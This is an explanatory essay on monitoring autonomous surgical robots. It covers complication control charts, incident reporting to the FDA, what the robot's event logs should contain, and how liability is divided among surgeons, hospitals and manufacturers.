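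An alarm does not prove that the robot is at fault, because the hospital may have started treating sicker patients. A risk-adjusted chart allows for this. If it is set to detect a doubling of the odds, a complication adds 0.67 for a patient with an expected risk of 2%, but only 0.51 for one with an expected risk of 20%. An outcome without a complication subtracts 0.02 for the lower-risk patient and 0.18 for the higher-risk one. The adjustment can hide a problem if the robot does unusually badly on high-risk patients, so the hospital should examine their results separately.

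Surgeons may find the score hard to interpret. In *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) combined the score with a simpler graph of how many more complications have occurred than expected. They tried the combined chart on almost 11,000 operations by 45 surgeons in Lyon. It highlights each period of deterioration, estimates how many complications were potentially avoidable, and resets the score after an alarm. For a robot, the hospital should also restart the chart after every software update, and return to closer supervision while it investigates an alarm.

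Some evidence suggests that control charts help patients. *Training and education provided to local change champions within implementation trials*, a review, summarises a trial in which hospitals that used them reduced major adverse events after surgery by 0.9 percentage points more than the other hospitals. The trial monitored human teams, and no comparable evidence exists for autonomous robots.

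### Reporting incidents

Complication charts show that complication rates have changed, but not why. Hospitals and regulators rely on reports of individual incidents to find the causes. The FDA collects these reports in a public database called MAUDE. US rules require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, as well as certain malfunctions. Hospitals must also report such deaths and serious injuries, but can choose whether to report malfunctions.

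Keenan and colleagues describe an analysis of 10,624 reports about robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013, covering about 1.75 million operations. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In 14.7% of the reports, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient, and in 8.6% an instrument activated or moved unintentionally.

We cannot tell from these numbers how often robots harm patients. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* points out that the FDA warns against calculating rates from the database. Staff leave some events unreported, and one person may report a software fault that another would ignore. The amount of detail also depends on who writes the report. A hospital that reports carefully may therefore look worse than one that doesn't.

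Autonomous robots would add another reporting gap. The analysis defined malfunctions as software, mechanical or electrical failures. A robot could clip the wrong duct without any of these failures, so staff might record a surgical complication and never send a device report. They may also leave out near misses, such as a wrong clip that the surgeon prevented. *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard way of reporting adverse events with surgical robots. That standard should have separate entries for wrong choices, near misses and failed takeovers.

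The robot can supply many of the details itself. O'Sullivan, Nevejans and colleagues, in *Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence*, call for a complete record of the robot's tasks and events, so that a surgeon can review what happened. They would also ban software changes during surgery. For a clipping robot, the record should include:

- the software version and the settings in use
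- the video and sensor data on which the robot based each decision
- the structure it identified, its confidence and what it proposed
- who approved, rejected or interrupted each action, and when
- the arm's movements and forces, and any warnings
- the patient's later complications, which the hospital has to add

If a clip ends up on the main bile duct, the record of the operation could show whether the surgeon marked the wrong duct, the software lost track of a correct mark, or the arm missed its target. Each cause needs a different remedy and may make a different party responsible. The hospital should keep its own copy, because the manufacturer has an interest in how people interpret the record.

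### Who is responsible for a robot's mistake

Existing lawsuits mostly concern robots that surgeons control. Keenan and colleagues reviewed 61 American malpractice cases from 2006 to 2021. The most common claim was negligent surgery, and the defence won 77.8% of the cases from 2014 onwards. In one later case, a patient died after the team missed a bowel leak. The court assigned 40% of the responsibility to the surgeon, 40% to a staffing agency and 20% to the hospital. In another, a robot's arm moved unexpectedly during a gallbladder removal and cut the liver. The claim alleged both a malfunction and improper use. It ended in a $700,000 settlement, which does not establish who was at fault.

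Responsibility for an autonomous robot's mistake could fall on three parties. The surgeon may be negligent for using the robot on an unsuitable patient, approving an obviously wrong clip or failing to take over when there was time. The hospital may be responsible for poor training, understaffing or ignoring an alarm on its monitoring chart. The manufacturer may be liable for a defective design or for failing to warn of a known weakness.

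Mello says that courts have not settled AI liability, mostly because nobody has brought the question before them. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and can make manufacturers liable for defects introduced by their updates. In the US, premarket approval protects manufacturers from many state-law claims, but 510(k) clearance generally does not. The stricter regulatory route could therefore leave injured patients with fewer claims against the manufacturer.

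One argument is that a supervisor who had no time to intervene should not be blamed, because people can fairly be blamed only for what they could have prevented. For example, a surgeon who needs six seconds to stop a robot cannot prevent a cut it makes after five. Blaming the surgeon would also give the manufacturer less reason to make the robot wait.

Agreeing to supervise the robot makes the surgeon responsible for the cut only if the surgeon knew, or should have known, that there would be too little time to take over. A common argument for holding the surgeon responsible is that they chose to use the robot and agreed to supervise it. O'Sullivan and colleagues expect a human operator to remain culpable even when a robot is in autonomous mode, since a robot cannot understand blame. But more of the responsibility belongs to the hospital if it never measured takeover times, or to the manufacturer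 if it overstated how easily surgeons could intervene.

Others worry that excusing surgeons would make them less careful or leave injured patients without compensation. The excuse would not cover a surgeon who was looking away or had ten seconds to act, and the robot's record could help show what happened. The hospital or manufacturer can compensate patients even if the surgeon is not blamed. There is therefore reason to investigate what the surgeon could have done, but not to hold the surgeon responsible for every mistake the robot makes.

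It is fairer to hold a surgeon responsible for an obvious error when the surgeon approves each clip without time pressure. It is less fair if the software convincingly highlighted the wrong duct and the manufacturer knew that such highlighting often misled surgeons. A manufacturer should not avoid responsibility for a poor design by adding an approval button.

Hospitals can settle some questions of responsibility in advance. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose "Robo-Terms", standard contract terms that divide responsibilities among the parties, modelled on the terms international traders use to decide who is responsible for goods at each stage of a journey. For a clipping robot, the surgeon could be responsible for marking where the clip goes, the manufacturer for keeping the clip on that mark, and the hospital for training and staffing. The parties should revise the contract whenever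 the robot gains a permission. If the manufacturer's software starts choosing the duct, for example, the manufacturer takes over a decision that the surgeon used to make.

Such a contract should not limit what patients can claim. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla Health from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm its AI causes. Hospitals could demand the same of a robot's manufacturer, and should refuse any clause that makes surgeons responsible for the robot's actions when they have no time to stop them.
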